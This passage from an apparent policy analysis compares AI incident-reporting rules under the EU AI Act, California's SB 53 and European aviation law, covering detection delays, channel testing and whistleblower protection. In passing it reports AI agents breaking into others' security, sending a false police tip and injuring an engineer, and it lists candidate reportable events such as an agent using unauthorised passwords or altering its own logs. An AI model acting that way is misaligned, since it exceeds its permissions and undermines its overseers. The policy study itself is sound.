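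The Swedish date is uncertain because the Article 73 deadline can run from when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The plant's managers knew about the burn on 3 January. If that was enough, the deadline passed 15 days later, before anyone suspected the agent. If they also needed to know that AI was involved, the 15 days began in March. Under the stricter reading, a firm could be punished for something it had no way of knowing, but it would also have a good reason to ask its customers about accidents.

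Different facts would change the deadlines or the recipients. If the engineer had died, both European deadlines would be 23 March. If the agent had caused a serious and irreversible disruption of the town's heating, they would be 15 March. If the developer found that the same agent was about to injure someone else, it would have 24 hours under SB 53 to tell a suitable authority. If the accident had happened a year earlier, the Swedish firm could have argued that the Omnibus had postponed the rules that made its system high-risk. That might have left the AI Office as the only European recipient.

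None of the three reports automatically goes to other heating plants that run the same agent. California's list of officials the state may forward a report to doesn't include foreign governments, so it gives Cal OES no clear way to alert its Swedish counterpart. The AI Office is better placed to connect the two European reports, if someone there notices that they describe the same burn. A common reference number would help, as it would with the federal offices.

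### Deadlines that ignore slow detection

In the hypothetical case, the Californian developer could take 70 days to notice the injury and another 15 to report it, 85 in total, without missing a deadline. If California adopted the 48-hour limit, the total would fall by only 15 per cent, to 72 days. Even China's four-hour limit would not shorten the 70 days. If detection takes *d* days and the legal deadline is *L* days, a lawful report can arrive as late as *d* + *L* days after the incident, and these laws set a numerical limit only on *L*.

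This creates a poor incentive. A developer that reads its transcripts every day will have more incidents to report than one that reads them twice a year. The second developer may look safer in the official figures and face no penalty for being slow. The false tip in Philadelphia shows how little a deadline might achieve. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and then nine days to notify the police, well within California's 15-day limit.

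There are good reasons to count the reporting deadline from when a company learns of an incident. Counting from the incident itself would make companies liable for not reporting failures that even careful monitoring might miss. It could also discourage a company from reporting an old incident, because the report would prove that the deadline had passed. A separate duty to look for incidents avoids these problems.

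Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three break-ins, but not the police tip or the visa forms, which didn't involve getting past anyone's security. It would also need to specify how quickly someone must read the monitor's alerts. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert, but its staff explained it away.

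SB 53 already offers a weaker remedy. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for failing to follow it. If a developer promises to review every high-risk run within a day and doesn't, the delay is a violation. But the developer writes the promise, so a cautious lawyer will keep it vague. State standards, another of the November recommendations, could replace these promises with a common minimum.

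### Whether anyone has to test the channel

SB 53 requires Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism but not to test it. Cal OES's page for the portal doesn't mention a test or an exercise. The AI Act's incident articles don't require the AI Office or national authorities to test their channels either. None of the recipients in the table appears to have announced an exercise for AI incident reports.

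Two of the Californian recommendations come closer. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down a model in an emergency, which would test the last step in the chain. After any real shutdown order, Cal OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, much as in an after-action report. But neither proposal would test whether an engineer recognises an incident or an official opens a report outside working hours.

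Cal OES could test its reporting channels without a new law. It could ask a few developers to submit marked test reports through the portal at random hours, and ask volunteers with no government contacts to do the same through the public form. It would then record how long each report took to reach someone who could assess it. Comparing the two groups would be especially useful because the law makes review of public reports optional.

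Any test harder than timing messages would need an outside examiner. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies they assess. The November recommendations suggest that state officials might assign evaluators to companies to reduce this pressure. If the network being tested includes Cal OES, another part of the state government would have to assign the evaluators.

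### What European aviation law adds

The American aviation system described earlier relies on voluntary reports. The EU requires some reports and protects the people who make them. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and certain others must report listed safety events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. They usually report to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. People can also voluntarily report other events.

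In return, an employer may not punish staff for what they report, and governments generally may not prosecute unintentional breaches that they learn about only from a report. The protection doesn't extend to wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Investigators also keep names out of the database. This arrangement, known as "just culture", allows an engineer who fitted the wrong part to admit it before the aircraft takes off again.

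The AI laws put the duty to report on the company. An employee who sees a warning sign has no personal deadline, and if a manager dismisses the sign, the company may never consider itself aware of an incident. In aviation, an engineer must personally report a problem within 72 hours of noticing it. A similar rule at OpenAI would have required the 27 June responders to send a written account of what they saw to someone outside their team. That person would then have read the warning before cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

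California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the threshold is high, at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that outside evaluators aren't protected from retaliation. The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. Even then, the law would mainly protect people who report somebody else's wrongdoing, and it usually wouldn't protect an on-call engineer who wanted to admit dismissing a real alert.

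Copying the European rule would take some work, because AI engineers would need a list of reportable events. Aviation regulators have long lists of such events, including engine failures and two aircraft passing too close together, and a pilot seldom has to wonder whether one has occurred. A list for AI might start with an agent that uses a password nobody gave it, contacts an outsider without instructions or alters its own logs. Engineers could recognise each listed event during ordinary work, without first estimating whether 50 people might die. The list would miss new kinds of failure, so staff would also need a channel for voluntary reports.
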